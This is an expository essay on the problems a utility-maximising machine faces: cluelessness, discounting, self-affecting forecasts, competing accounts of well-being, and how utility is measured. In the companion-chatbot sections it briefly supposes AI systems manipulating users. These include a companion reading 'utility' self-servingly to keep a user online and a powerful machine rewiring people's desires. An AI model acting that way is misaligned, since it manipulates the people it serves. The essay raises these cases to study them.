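Greaves calls cases like the old lady's simple cluelessness. She thinks complex cluelessness is a more serious problem. It arises when there is evidence about the remote effects, but that evidence conflicts and nobody knows how to weigh it.

Her example is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which gives out insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators have fairly good data on how many deaths of young children the nets prevent. But preventing those deaths also changes the size of the population, because the survivors may have children of their own and because lower child mortality affects how many children people have. People disagree about whether the world is overpopulated or underpopulated. Foreign-funded health care might also reduce the pressure on governments to provide their own. These indirect effects could be much larger than the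 benefit to the children, and there are serious arguments both that they are good and that they are bad.

The principle of indifference doesn't apply here, because the arguments on the two sides are not mirror images. To see the effect on a decision, suppose that a donation has a direct benefit of 1 and an indirect effect of either +3 or −3. If the probability that the indirect effect is bad is q, the expected value of donating is

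1 + 3(1 − q) − 3q = 4 − 6q

Donating is better than doing nothing if q is below two-thirds. If a donor thinks the evidence supports any value of q from 0.3 to 0.8, the expected value of donating ranges from 2.2 down to −0.8.

One response is to pick a value of q and act on it, as a program that needs a single number will do. Greaves thinks this may be right, but she also considers whether a reasonable person would keep the whole range. That person would need a new rule for choosing. A liberal rule forbids an action only if some alternative is better for every value in the range, so it permits both donating and not donating. A restrictive rule forbids an action if an alternative is better for any value in the range, so it forbids both. Neither rule tells the donor what to do. If a machine reported only its best guess for q, its users would not see this problem, so it should at least show them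 the range.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cluelessness fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. The distinction does look fragile, because even slight evidence that helping old ladies across roads affects traffic deaths or later elections would make that simple case begin to look complex. A machine that is better than people at finding such evidence might run into complex cluelessness more often.

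### How much the future counts

Designers can avoid some of these problems by having the machine ignore the distant future. It might stop counting after a fixed number of years, called its planning horizon, or give later results less weight. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, write the second method as a sum over time. In slightly simplified notation, the value of an action a is

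Σ γ^t × E(v_t given a), over t = 0, 1, 2, …

where E(v_t given a) is the expected value of the state of the world at time t if the machine takes action a. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If it is 1, all times count equally, and if it is 0, only the immediate result counts.

A machine that manages a city's flood budget could spend the money on emergency relief, which does 100 units of good this year, or on restoring a wetland, which does 5 units a year for 50 years, starting this year.

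| How the machine counts the future | Relief | Wetland | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the first 10 years | 100 | 50 | Relief |
| All 50 years equally | 100 | 250 | Wetland |
| Discount factor of 0.97 | 100 | 130 | Wetland |
| Discount factor of 0.95 | 100 | 92 | Relief |

The machine's forecasts and yearly utilities are the same in every row. The choice changes when the discount factor drops below about 0.955, and few city councils would have a firm opinion on whether 0.95 or 0.97 is right.

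Economists routinely discount future amounts of money, but Card and Smith see no obvious reason to do the same with moral value. They compare distance in time to distance in space, which doesn't make a life matter less. They add that future people can't argue for their own interests. Over long periods, discounting gives results that are hard to accept. With a yearly discount factor of 0.95, 28,000 deaths 200 years from now would count for less than one death today.

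Card and Smith also think that discounting is hard to avoid in practice, because forecasts get less accurate further into the future. But a designer can put this uncertainty into the probabilities instead. If there is a 3 per cent chance each year that a storm destroys the wetland for good, its expected benefit already falls by 3 per cent a year, and adding a discount factor of 0.97 would count the same risk twice. A short horizon does make planning easier. Without any limit on the number of steps, the planning problem is undecidable.

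### People react to the machine

People, unlike wetlands, may change their behaviour when they learn what the machine has predicted or done. Suppose a main road takes 30 minutes and a side road takes 10, plus one minute for every 50 drivers that an app sends there. The app uses past traffic to predict that the side road will take 10 minutes. If it tells all its 2,000 users this and they all take the side road, the journey will take 50 minutes.

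The app could allow for this and send only 1,000 drivers. The side road would then take 30 minutes as well, so the prediction would be accurate but nobody would save any time. Sending 500 drivers would save the most time in total, with each of them saving 10 minutes. But any of the other 1,500 would also be better off on the side road, and if enough of them noticed and switched, the saving would disappear. The app therefore has to predict how drivers will respond to its advice, including whether they will keep following it.

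Card and Smith give the example of a legislator who wants to regulate how banks decide on loans. The legislator will find it very hard to work out the expected results of a rule, because the banks will look for ways to pursue their own interests while obeying the letter of the law. A record of how banks behaved before the rule may not show how they will behave after it.

Price forecasts can change prices. Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, said in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that AI forecasts probably already have a small effect on markets, since some of his customers use them when deciding on trades. If many traders buy a share because a system predicts it will rise, they may push the price up, at least for a while. The forecast would then look accurate even if the reasoning behind it was wrong.

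Predicting an action's effects becomes harder still when the people affected are also trying to predict the machine. Game theorists look for equilibria, in which nobody would do better by changing only their own behaviour. Stenseke lists results showing that even with two players, finding the equilibrium that is best for the worse-off player is NP-hard. Here too, the worst cases may be untypical and approximations may be useful, but the machine also has to guess how well the other players can calculate.

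### How well AI systems forecast events

AI systems have recently become very good at one part of this work, giving probabilities for events in the news. To measure their skill, researchers ask them questions whose answers nobody knows yet, then score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. A common measure is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 0.5 gives 0.25.

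As recently as February 2026, skilled people still forecast better than AI systems. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, announced FutureEval, a benchmark that compares AI systems with the platform's users and with a selected group of professional forecasters. Metaculus then projected that AI systems could overtake its users as a group by April 2026 and the professionals by the middle of 2027.

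AI systems then improved quickly. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found that they had probably matched superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records, on its ForecastBench questions. On September 5th, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and people came third and fourth.

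Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that parity on ForecastBench means the AI and human results were statistically indistinguishable, so a small difference in skill could remain. The newsletter's author, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares recent tournaments to exhibition matches and doesn't think they prove that AI systems are the equals of human forecasters. Luck also affects results. Preseen came third in the spring cup but missed the top five in the summer one. One of its developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market, but that was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it is weak evidence of what a typical AI forecaster would earn.

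The best forecasting systems usually combine language models with forecasting tools. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind these specialised systems. In some of them, several models research different parts of a question and then debate the answer. The systems can also read far more than a person could. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. Telling the Future lists these systems' weaknesses as including overconfidence, occasional errors in applying probability and missed connections between events.

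### Forecasting events and forecasting effects

A machine choosing between actions needs to predict what would happen if it took each one. Being good at ordinary forecasting, which means predicting whether something will happen, may not make it good at this. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's article, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, such as how a Democratic win in the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts told Astral Codex Ten that they think AI systems are still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but that they expect gradual improvement.

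A correct conditional forecast may not describe an effect. Suppose that the economy is equally likely to be weak or strong before an election. If it is weak, the Democrats have an 80 per cent chance of winning and the market has a 40 per cent chance of crashing. If it is strong, the Democrats have a 40 per cent chance of winning and the market has a 10 per cent chance of crashing. The election result has no influence on the market. The chance of a crash is then 30 per cent if the Democrats win and 17.5 per cent if they lose. Both forecasts are exactly right, but voting Republican would not make a crash less likely. The forecasts differ only because the Democrats are more likely to win when the economy is weak, which is also when a crash is more likely.

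Conditional forecasts are also difficult to score. If someone forecasts what will happen if each party wins an election, only one party wins, so nobody finds out whether the other forecast was accurate. Questions in forecasting tournaments tend to have clear answers within months, while a consequentialist machine needs to consider effects that are vague, spread over many people or decades away.

Ordinary forecasting tournaments don't account for the effects of the forecaster's own actions. A contestant who predicts an epidemic normally has no influence on whether it happens. But if a health ministry's system gave the epidemic a probability of 0.9 and the ministry prevented it by acting on the warning, the system's Brier score would be 0.81, far worse than the 0.25 it would have received for answering 0.5. Training the system to improve that score could make it give fewer useful warnings.

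A better test is to have the system forecast the result of each available action, choose between the actions at random in some cases, and compare the forecasts with what happens. A hospital can do this with two treatments that doctors consider equally acceptable. It is much harder for a ministry facing an epidemic, because the ministry gets only one chance to act and can't ethically choose at random.

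## What utility is supposed to measure

Even a machine with perfect forecasts would need a value of U(o) for each outcome, and its designers have to choose what that number measures. JEREMY's designers chose pleasure. Other philosophers would choose satisfied preferences, or a list of goods such as knowledge and friendship. These accounts of what makes a life go well support the same verdict on most everyday choices, but they can support different verdicts on a companion system, a chatbot that people talk to as they would to a friend.

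Suppose Ana talks to such a system for eight hours a day. She enjoys it and wants to go on, but she has stopped answering her friends' messages and they are starting to give up on her. The system can keep talking for as long as she likes, or it can stop after an hour a day and encourage her to see her friends. To keep the example simple, only Ana's own good counts here.

### Pleasure and pain

Hedonists think that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Their best argument is that pleasure and pain matter without further explanation. People can usually say what they want money for, but hardly anyone needs a reason to want a toothache to stop. Hedonism also explains why an outcome is good for a particular person, since the outcome has to affect how her own life feels.

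A hedonistic machine needs an estimate of how strongly Ana feels, and for how long, under each policy. Suppose an hour with the system gives her 2 units of pleasure, an hour with friends gives 3 and an hour alone gives 0. Talking to the system for all eight hours gives 8 × 2 = 16. With the limit, she spends one hour with the system, three with friends and four alone, which gives 2 + 9 + 0 = 11, so the machine should keep talking. But if the novelty wears off and an hour with the system gives her less than about 1.3, the limit is better. The machine therefore has to forecast her feelings over months or years.

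The chatbot also has to recognise pleasure. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) cite an emerging consensus among neuroscientists that pleasure is a kind of gloss that brain regions called hedonic hotspots add to sensations, rather than a sensation itself. The chatbot can't observe these regions. It has only its user's words and the time she spends talking, and people can spend a lot of time on things they don't much enjoy.

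The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, from 1974. The machine could give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life, and you would believe they were real. If only pleasure mattered, you should plug in. Many people would refuse because they want to have friends and write novels, not only to feel as if they did. Ana's situation is a mild version of this if she feels that the system cares about her but it doesn't.

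Hedonists reply that people may refuse the machine because they distrust it or are attached to the life they already have. Someone who learned that she had been in the machine all along might not want to leave. This reply weakens the evidence from the thought experiment, but it gives a person who wants real friends no reason to stop wanting them. *Action Guidance and Moral Intuitions*, a dissertation, partially defends hedonistic act utilitarianism against objections from intuition, and it also has to examine what "pleasure minus pain" means.

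### Satisfied preferences

On the second account, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. This leaves the judgement to her, which is the best argument for it. It also explains why somebody who wants real friends might be right to refuse the experience machine, which wouldn't give her any.

A machine applying this account needs to know what Ana wants and how strongly, which it might try to learn from her choices or what she says. It also needs to know whether her desires are satisfied. Muehlhauser and Helm mention the distinction between a desire that is satisfied and one that the person only believes is satisfied. If belief were enough, the companion could satisfy Ana's wish for loyal friends by sending her fake messages from them.

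Ana wants to keep talking, so a machine that satisfies her current preferences will let her. But if she doesn't know that her friends are about to stop calling, her choice may not reflect what she cares about most. The usual reply is to count informed preferences, the ones she would have if she knew the relevant facts and thought them through. This makes the machine's task much harder, because nobody can observe what a better-informed Ana would choose. It also lets the machine overrule Ana's actual choice whenever its model predicts that she would choose differently if she were better informed.

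Information doesn't help if Ana's preferences have adapted to her situation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) takes this point from Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who observed that people's preferences adjust to what is available to them. After a year without friends, Ana may know all the facts and no longer want friends. The companion would then be satisfying a preference it had helped to create.

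If the machine ignored every preference it had influenced, it would also ignore changes that people welcome. For example, somebody may practise an art form to learn to appreciate it, and a machine that taught her would be influencing her preferences. Designers would need to separate legitimate changes from illegitimate ones, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see no obvious way to do that.

### A list of goods

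Objective-list theorists think that some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Typical lists include friendship, knowledge, achievement and health, and often pleasure too. The best argument for such a list is that it deals with both the experience machine and adapted preferences. If friendship is on the list, Ana has lost something by losing her friends, even if she is happy and no longer misses them.

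One objection is that somebody has to write the list. Proposed lists differ, and a company that put its own into a popular chatbot could impose it on millions of people who never agreed to it. Defenders reply that hedonism is also a list, and somebody chose its single item. They can also add autonomy, the good of running one's own life, to the list, which gives the machine a reason not to interfere.

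That helps, but the machine still needs a measure of each good and a weight for it. Suppose that talking all day scores 8 for pleasure, 1 for friendship and 9 for autonomy, and that the daily limit scores 6, 7 and 5. With equal weights, both policies score 18. If friendship counts double, the limit wins by 25 to 19, and if autonomy counts double, talking all day wins by 27 to 23. The designers would also have to decide whether Ana's relationship with the companion counts as a friendship.

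| Account | What the machine needs to know | Likely verdict | What could reverse it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pleasure and pain | How strongly Ana will feel, and for how long | Keep talking | Her enjoyment fades |
| Current preferences | What she wants now, and how strongly | Keep talking | She already cares more about keeping her friends |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she knew the facts and thought them through | Limit the conversations | She would still choose the system |
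| List of goods | How much of each good she has, and its weight | Limit the conversations if friendship has extra weight | Autonomy has extra weight |

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* explores a hybrid of the two accounts that counts all of a person's preferences but gives more weight to the parts of the brain that produce pleasure and pain. The essay reports strong intuitions on both sides but leans towards idealised preferences, and it leaves open how to compare the strengths of preferences.

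### Theories that agree until a machine applies them

Choosing one of these accounts still leaves much of U undecided. *Which consequentialism?* (Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton, 2009) describes consequentialism as having many "free variables", choices on which people's intuitions conflict. LessWrong's *Moral divergence*, a summary of that paper, gives examples. Hedonists disagree about how much each degree of pleasure or pain is worth. Preference utilitarians disagree about what a preference is, and about whether it has to be satisfied in fact or only in the person's experience. All utilitarians also have to choose how to compare and combine different people's utilities. Ten independent choices with two options each would give 1,024 versions of consequentialism.

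In practice, people who hold different versions recommend roughly similar actions, but Shulman and colleagues argue that machines built on those versions would not necessarily behave alike. They draw on research in psychology and neuroscience which suggests that people's moral decisions come mostly from unconscious intuitions, and that the principles people cite are mostly justifications they think of afterwards. If so, a hedonist and a preference utilitarian behave alike because they share many intuitions, whatever their theories imply. A machine that followed only the explicit theory would lack any intuition that its designers had not specified.

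The difference matters more as the machine gains more options. *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence* (2009), a companion paper by the same three researchers, points out that work on machine ethics usually assumes that machines will have less autonomy than people and that developers will improve them step by step within human society. It adds that these assumptions may not hold for machines with human-level or greater abilities.

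Muehlhauser and Helm imagine how an extremely powerful machine might apply two of the theories. To maximise pleasure, it might fill its surroundings with tiny digital minds, each repeating a single blissful experience. To satisfy human desires, it might rewire people's brains so that they wanted only to lie quietly on the ground. That could be easier than satisfying the desires people have now, which are often inconsistent and conflict with other people's. A hospital robot with either goal would bring a thirsty patient a glass of water, so watching it would not show which theory it followed.

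Shulman and colleagues' argument applies most clearly to programs like JEREMY, which contain a theory and nothing else. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and may pick up many intuitions that an explicit theory leaves out. But they might lose these intuitions in further training, as the emergent misalignment of GPT-4o suggests. According to the LessWrong summary, Shulman and colleagues were also wary of machines that learn their values, because such machines can generalise wrongly. They recommended drawing on moral psychology to develop better ethical theories first.

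### For and against aiming at preferences

An essay on the website Reducing Suffering argues that machines should be built to follow preference utilitarianism. Critics of other theories usually object that a machine applying the theory consistently would do something nobody wants, such as set up a dictatorship or kill one person for organs that would save several others. If nobody wants that outcome, a preference utilitarian machine has a reason to avoid it. If people want to govern themselves, the machine will let them, unless other preferences outweigh that one. The designers also don't have to list everything people value, because the theory covers whatever those values turn out to be.

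The essay also argues that nobody can define pleasure for every possible kind of agent without relying on preferences. That may be true, but its author accepts that preferences need a definition too, and considers this the only remaining problem.

The objection that nobody wants a machine to rewire their brain works only if the designers have already decided which changes in preference to respect. After the rewiring, people would have exactly what they then wanted. If these new desires count as much as the old ones, enough of them could outweigh today's objections. If only existing preferences count, the machine has no reason to create new desires just to satisfy them, but it also has to ignore any preferences that people later acquire by learning or growing up.

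Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences are the wrong target for most general-purpose systems. A preference orders two options but leaves out the reasons for the ordering. If Ana chose the companion over a party last Friday, she may have been tired, she may dislike crowds, or she may prefer the companion to people in general. These reasons lead to different predictions about whether she would like a quiet dinner with one friend. Predicting what she would endorse in new situations requires knowing which values she is applying, such as honesty, health or humour, and how she trades them off.

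They make a related criticism of reward models, the networks that developers train on human judgements to score another model's outputs. The people giving these judgements usually assess whether a reply is good of its kind, by how well it follows an instruction or how helpful or harmless it is. A companion trained on a million such judgements might be excellent at writing warm, interesting replies, even if the judgements contain no information about whether eight hours of them a day is good for Ana.

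Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score can be adequate for narrow tasks, such as planning a trip or buying groceries, where people are willing to trade price against quality. For a general assistant, they propose that everyone with a stake negotiate and agree on standards suited to its social role. Standards for an AI companion might include not encouraging users to cut themselves off from other people, even if they seem happy to do so.

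This replaces the question of who writes the list with the question of who takes part in the negotiation. But agreeing that a companion should not isolate its users is probably easier than agreeing on a complete theory of the good life. A consequentialist could also accept such standards as a decision procedure, but would still need a way to measure their results.

### How strictly a machine should read "utility"

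Whatever the designers decide, the machine has to interpret the words they use. In *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan argues that every existing way of handling this interpretation fails, which leaves designers with a trilemma.

They can give the machine a strict definition. If utility means the user's self-reported enjoyment per day, the companion will keep talking to Ana until she reports enjoying herself less. Arvan objects that people don't apply moral terms this rigidly, so any fixed definition will lead to results that many or most of them reject. Adding exceptions doesn't help, because people don't agree on the exceptions either.

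Designers can instead let the machine choose between several readings of "utility", as people do when they argue about what a principle means. But nobody knows how much freedom to allow, and people are good at finding readings that excuse what they already wanted to do. A companion that also aimed to keep its users online could read "utility" as pleasure while Ana was enjoying herself, and as current preferences once she was miserable but couldn't stop.

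The remaining option is to let the machine learn the meaning from human behaviour. It would then learn from people's cruelty and dishonesty as well as their kindness. Arvan cites a Microsoft chatbot that learned to produce racist and genocidal statements in less than a day. He also thinks a learning system's behaviour is too hard to predict.

Arvan tests the trilemma on GenEth, a later program by the Andersons that derives ethical principles from ethicists' judgements about particular cases. The Andersons reported that its answers matched those of five ethicists 88 per cent of the time on 24 multiple-choice questions. Arvan replies that the questions were easy ones, such as what to do about a bale of hay in the road, and that counting agreements ignores how bad the disagreements are. He argues that even 99 per cent agreement would be unacceptable if the other 1 per cent included something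 horrendous. The expected-utility calculations for rare harmful outputs support this point.

His own solution is to give machines the ability and motivation to imagine alternative pasts and futures from other people's points of view, as people do when they decide what a moral term should cover. The machines would try to stay within the range of interpretations the community currently accepts, and follow that range as it changes.

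Language models have made the trilemma less stark since Arvan wrote about it. They learn from what people write about right and wrong as well as from what people do, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think they may approximate the meaning of many moral terms. A designer could ask a model to apply several readings of "utility" to Ana's case and report where the results differ. But the model could still misread a case unlike any in its training data, and the designer would still have to decide what to do about the differences.

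### Goods without a common scale

Each of these accounts needs to put every outcome on one scale, which may be impossible for some outcomes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can stay in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country with material security and no political freedom. She may not think either option is better, but also not think the two are equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap. Goods are incommensurable when no common measure can settle the choice between them.

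A small improvement to one option can distinguish a gap in someone's preferences from a tie. Suppose someone has no preference between staying (D) and moving (S), and is then offered an extra $100 a year if she moves (S+). She prefers S+ to S, but she still has no preference between S+ and D, because the money is trivial compared with what is at stake. No utility function can represent these preferences. If neither D nor S has the higher utility, then U(D) = U(S). Since U(S+) > U(S), U(S+) > U(D), which implies that she prefers S+ to D, and she does not. A machine that gives each option a single number will therefore treat the $100 as decisive.

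Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people had incomplete preferences, so the problem arises in practice as well as in theory. Sometimes people have incomplete preferences because they haven't thought hard enough. But if someone has no existing view about how much freedom to give up for more security, further thought may not produce one.

A common argument against gaps is that they can leave a person worse off. She might swap S+ for D and then D for S, since she has no preference against either swap, and end up $100 a year poorer. But she can avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one she has given up. A machine can follow the same rule, although it has to keep a record of what it gave up.

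Designers can also replace the single number with a separate score for each good, or with a range. Suppose that, under reasonable exchange rates between pleasure, friendship and autonomy, talking to Ana all day scores between 12 and 18, and the daily limit scores between 10 and 14. The ranges overlap, so the machine can rank the two policies only if one scores higher at every exchange rate. It can still rule out a third policy, hiding her friends' messages, if that scores between 2 and 6.

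The expected-utility formula also works with ranges. If a policy has a 0.9 chance of a result worth 12 to 18 and a 0.1 chance of one worth 0 to 4, its expected utility is between 10.8 and 16.6. Better forecasts would not remove this range, because it comes from the exchange rates. Where the machine can't rank the policies, it could explain the trade-off to Ana and let her choose, provided that a year of talking to it hasn't changed what she wants.

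## Turning choices and reports into numbers

The expected-utility sum requires cardinal utilities, but ordinary choices only show how someone ranks the options. If Ana picks the companion over a party, she might prefer it slightly or enormously. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to infer the strength of such preferences from the choices people make when offered gambles.

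### Utility from gambles

Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered a person choosing between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. They treated the probabilities as objective chances, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, like those of a fair die. Their theorem rests on four axioms about her preferences:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, she prefers one of them or is indifferent.
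- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, there is some chance of getting A, with C otherwise, that she likes exactly as much as B.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she still prefers A when both are mixed in the same proportion with some third lottery.

They proved that if her preferences satisfy all four axioms, one can give each outcome a utility such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The converse also holds.

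Suppose a person ranks outcome B best, W worst and M in between. By continuity, some chance of B, say 0.7, with W otherwise, is exactly as good to her as M. Now suppose a lottery gives her a 0.5 chance of M and a 0.5 chance of W. By independence, she is indifferent to replacing M with its equivalent gamble, which gives her a 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 chance of B, with W otherwise. Every lottery over these outcomes reduces in this way to some chance of B, and she prefers the lottery with the largest chance. That chance is the lottery's expected utility if B has a utility of 1, M has 0.7 and W has 0.

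Real people don't always satisfy the axioms. Somebody with a preferential gap between freedom and security violates completeness. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in which many people violate independence. In the first, they can have $1 million for certain, or a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. In the second, they choose between an 11 per cent chance of $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, and many of the same people choose the chance of $5 million. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that 0.11 × U($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × U($5 million), and the second implies the reverse, so no utilities fit both choices.

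The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* covers the best-known ways in which people's choices violate expected utility theory, along with some rival theories. Defenders of expected utility reply that its axioms describe how people ought to choose. That may be a good reason to build a machine that obeys the axioms, but anyone measuring a person's utilities has to start from the choices she actually makes.

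### Working a standard gamble

Health researchers use gambles to measure how good or bad it is to live with an illness. *The Impact of Underlying Conditions on Quality-of-Life Measurement*, a review about patients with chronic wounds, describes this method, the standard gamble. The interviewer asks a patient to choose between living with the illness for a given number of years and accepting a treatment. The treatment gives her normal health for the same number of years with probability p, and otherwise kills her at once. The interviewer varies p until she has no preference between the two options.

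Suppose a patient with severe back pain accepts the treatment if it has a 90 per cent chance of success, refuses it at 50 per cent, and can't decide at 70 per cent. If normal health has a utility of 1 and death has 0, then living with back pain has a utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

The 0 and the 1 are arbitrary, like the zero and the size of a degree on a thermometer. If a researcher multiplies every utility by 50 and adds 10, death gets 10, back pain gets 45 and normal health gets 60. The new numbers still fit the patient's choices. A treatment with an 80 per cent chance of success has an expected utility of 0.8 on the first scale, compared with 0.7 for back pain, and 50 on the second, compared with 45. It would be meaningless to call normal health six times as good as death because 60 is six times 10. But ratios of differences stay the same. On both scales, the step from death to back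 pain is 2⅓ times the step from back pain to normal health. Each patient has her own zero and unit, so the theorem doesn't allow us to compare one patient's 0.7 with another's.

The 0.7 also mixes how bad the pain is with how the patient feels about risk. Suppose two patients think back pain takes away half of what makes a healthy life good. One is neutral about risk and is indifferent at p = 0.5. The other hates gambling with his life and won't accept the gamble if p is below 0.7. The standard gamble gives back pain a utility of 0.5 for the first patient and 0.7 for the second. A machine that used these figures to decide whom to treat would calculate a gain of 0.5 from curing the first and only 0.3 from curing the second, because the second is cautious. Some economists would say that strength of preference means nothing apart from choices like these, but a utilitarian who wants U to measure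 how good a life is can't easily accept that.

### Two methods with different answers

The time trade-off measures utility without using probabilities. *Health-Related Quality of Life of Patients with Epidermolysis bullosa and Carers*, on a rare disease that makes the skin blister, used it to value several states of health. Members of the British public read a description of each state and said whether they would rather live in it for ten years and then die, or live in full health for a shorter time t. The interviewer varied t until the person had no preference between the two. The state's utility is that t divided by ten, so somebody who is indifferent at seven years gives it a utility of 0.7.

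If the two methods measured the same thing, they would give the same values. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019) compared them in *QALYs without bias* by asking 97 students in Rotterdam to imagine falling ill at 50 with 20 years left to live. The corrected columns are explained below.

| State of health | Standard gamble | Time trade-off | Standard gamble, corrected | Time trade-off, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
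| Slight problems with walking and usual activities | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Moderate problems with walking, slight ones with usual activities, slight pain | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Moderate problems with walking and usual activities, slight ones with self-care, severe pain | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

The gap between the uncorrected values can change a decision. Health economists calculate quality-adjusted life years by multiplying a state's utility by the years someone spends in it. Suppose a hospital can either cure a patient who would otherwise spend ten years in the worst of these states, or give another patient 5.5 extra years in full health. The cure is worth 10 × (1 − 0.39) = 6.1 quality-adjusted years by the time trade-off but only 4.8 by the standard gamble, so a hospital choosing the option with more quality-adjusted years would pick the cure under the first method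 and the extra years under the second.

Lipman and colleagues explain the gap with prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people actually choose. People give losses more weight than equal gains (loss aversion), which raises the results of both the gamble and the trade-off. They also tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, which affects only the gamble. They value extra years less the more years they already have, and this affects only the trade-off.

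Lipman and colleagues measured all three tendencies in each student and corrected for them. For the standard gamble, the corrected utility is

U = w(p) / [w(p) + λ × w′(1 − p)]

where w and w′ are the weights the student gives to the chances of gaining and losing, and λ is how many times as much a loss counts as a gain. The median λ was 2. A student with that λ who weighs probabilities accurately and is indifferent at p = 0.7 gets a corrected utility of 0.7 / (0.7 + 2 × 0.3), or about 0.54. Part of the original 0.7 came from fear of losing the years she had.

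After the corrections, the two methods gave values within 0.04 of each other, and the differences were no longer statistically significant. But when the team used standard curves for the corrections instead of following each student's answers closely, gaps of about 0.1 remained. And 29 of the students had valued at least one state below another that was as bad or worse in every respect. The corrected values also seem too low, so the two methods could both be wrong even though they agree. The official Dutch value for the mildest state is 0.876, compared with 0.49 here, though young, healthy students may see illness differently from the public.

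It also isn't obvious that anyone should make these corrections. Lipman and colleagues take no position on whether loss aversion is irrational. If a patient still cares more about losing a year than about gaining one after careful thought, a machine that removed this difference from her utilities would no longer be serving her preferences.

The same method can give different answers depending on how the interviewer frames the question. Attema, Edelaar-Peeters and colleagues (2013), in *Time trade-off*, report that researchers have no agreed version of the task and that values from different versions can't be compared. One version adds years of full health before the illness, and another adds them after it. Versteegh, Attema and colleagues (2013), in *Time to tweak the TTO*, found lower values when the healthy years came after the illness. The length of the illness also changed the relative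 importance of different aspects of health. This is a problem because the method requires a state's value not to depend on how long it lasts, as *A Generalized Measurement Model to Quantify Health* points out.

### Prices, ratings and feelings

Most decisions don't involve a risk of death, and researchers have other ways to measure how much people value things. The table compares four of them.

| Method | What the person does | What it is closest to measuring | What can distort it |
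| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choices | Picks one of the available options | Current preferences | Habit, mistakes and missing information |
| Willingness to pay | Names or pays the highest price she would accept | Strength of preference, in money | Her wealth and the wording of the question |
| Life satisfaction | Rates her life as a whole, often from 0 to 10 | Her own judgement of how her life is going | How she uses the scale and whom she compares herself with |
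| Moment-by-moment reports | Says how she feels whenever her phone prompts her | Pleasure and pain | The timing of the prompts, and reluctance to admit feeling bad |

Suppose Ana chooses the companion every evening, would pay $40 a month for it and reports feeling 8 out of 10 while she talks to it. But she rates her life at 4 out of 10 because she has hardly any friends left. All four measurements can be accurate. A designer who picks one of them as the machine's target is partly choosing between the accounts of a good life, even if the reason for picking it was that the data were easy to collect.

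The Happier Lives Institute's *The Comparability of Subjective Scales* describes how economists came to associate utility with preferences and largely gave up measuring feelings, until interest returned in the 1970s. The UK Treasury's guidance on judging policies now draws on life satisfaction scores. But a machine has to average such scores to use them in an expected-utility sum, and economists dispute whether the averages mean anything.

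### Can anyone average satisfaction scores?

Suppose that three people in one village each rate their lives at 6, and that three people in another answer 4, 5 and 10. The averages are 6 and 6.33, so the second village is happier if all the steps on the scale are the same size. But if each step above 6 stands for only half as much extra satisfaction as each step below it, the 10 should count as 8. The second village's average then falls to 5.67, and the first village is happier. Nothing in the answers shows whether the steps are equal.

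*The sad truth about happiness scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) argues that this problem affects nearly all research on happiness. Surveys often offer only a few answers, such as "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy", so people who give the same answer may not be equally happy. The usual statistical models fill in the missing detail by assuming that happiness in each group follows a distribution of a particular shape. Bond and Lang show that such a model can show which group is happier on average only if the spread is exactly equal in both. They reversed the standard results in nine prominent areas of happiness research, using transformations of the scale that they consider plausible. They dispute, for example, the well-known claim that marriage makes people happier.

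*Analyzing Subjective Well-Being Data with Misclassification* (2019) replies that researchers should interpret the results as medians, because stretching the scale doesn't change who is in the middle. In the example, the first village has the higher median, 6 against 5, however uneven the steps are. Many findings about which group's typical member is happier therefore still hold. But the median isn't enough for a consequentialist who adds up utilities, because it can miss changes in the total. If the unhappiest person in the second village fell from 4 to 0, the median would still be 5.

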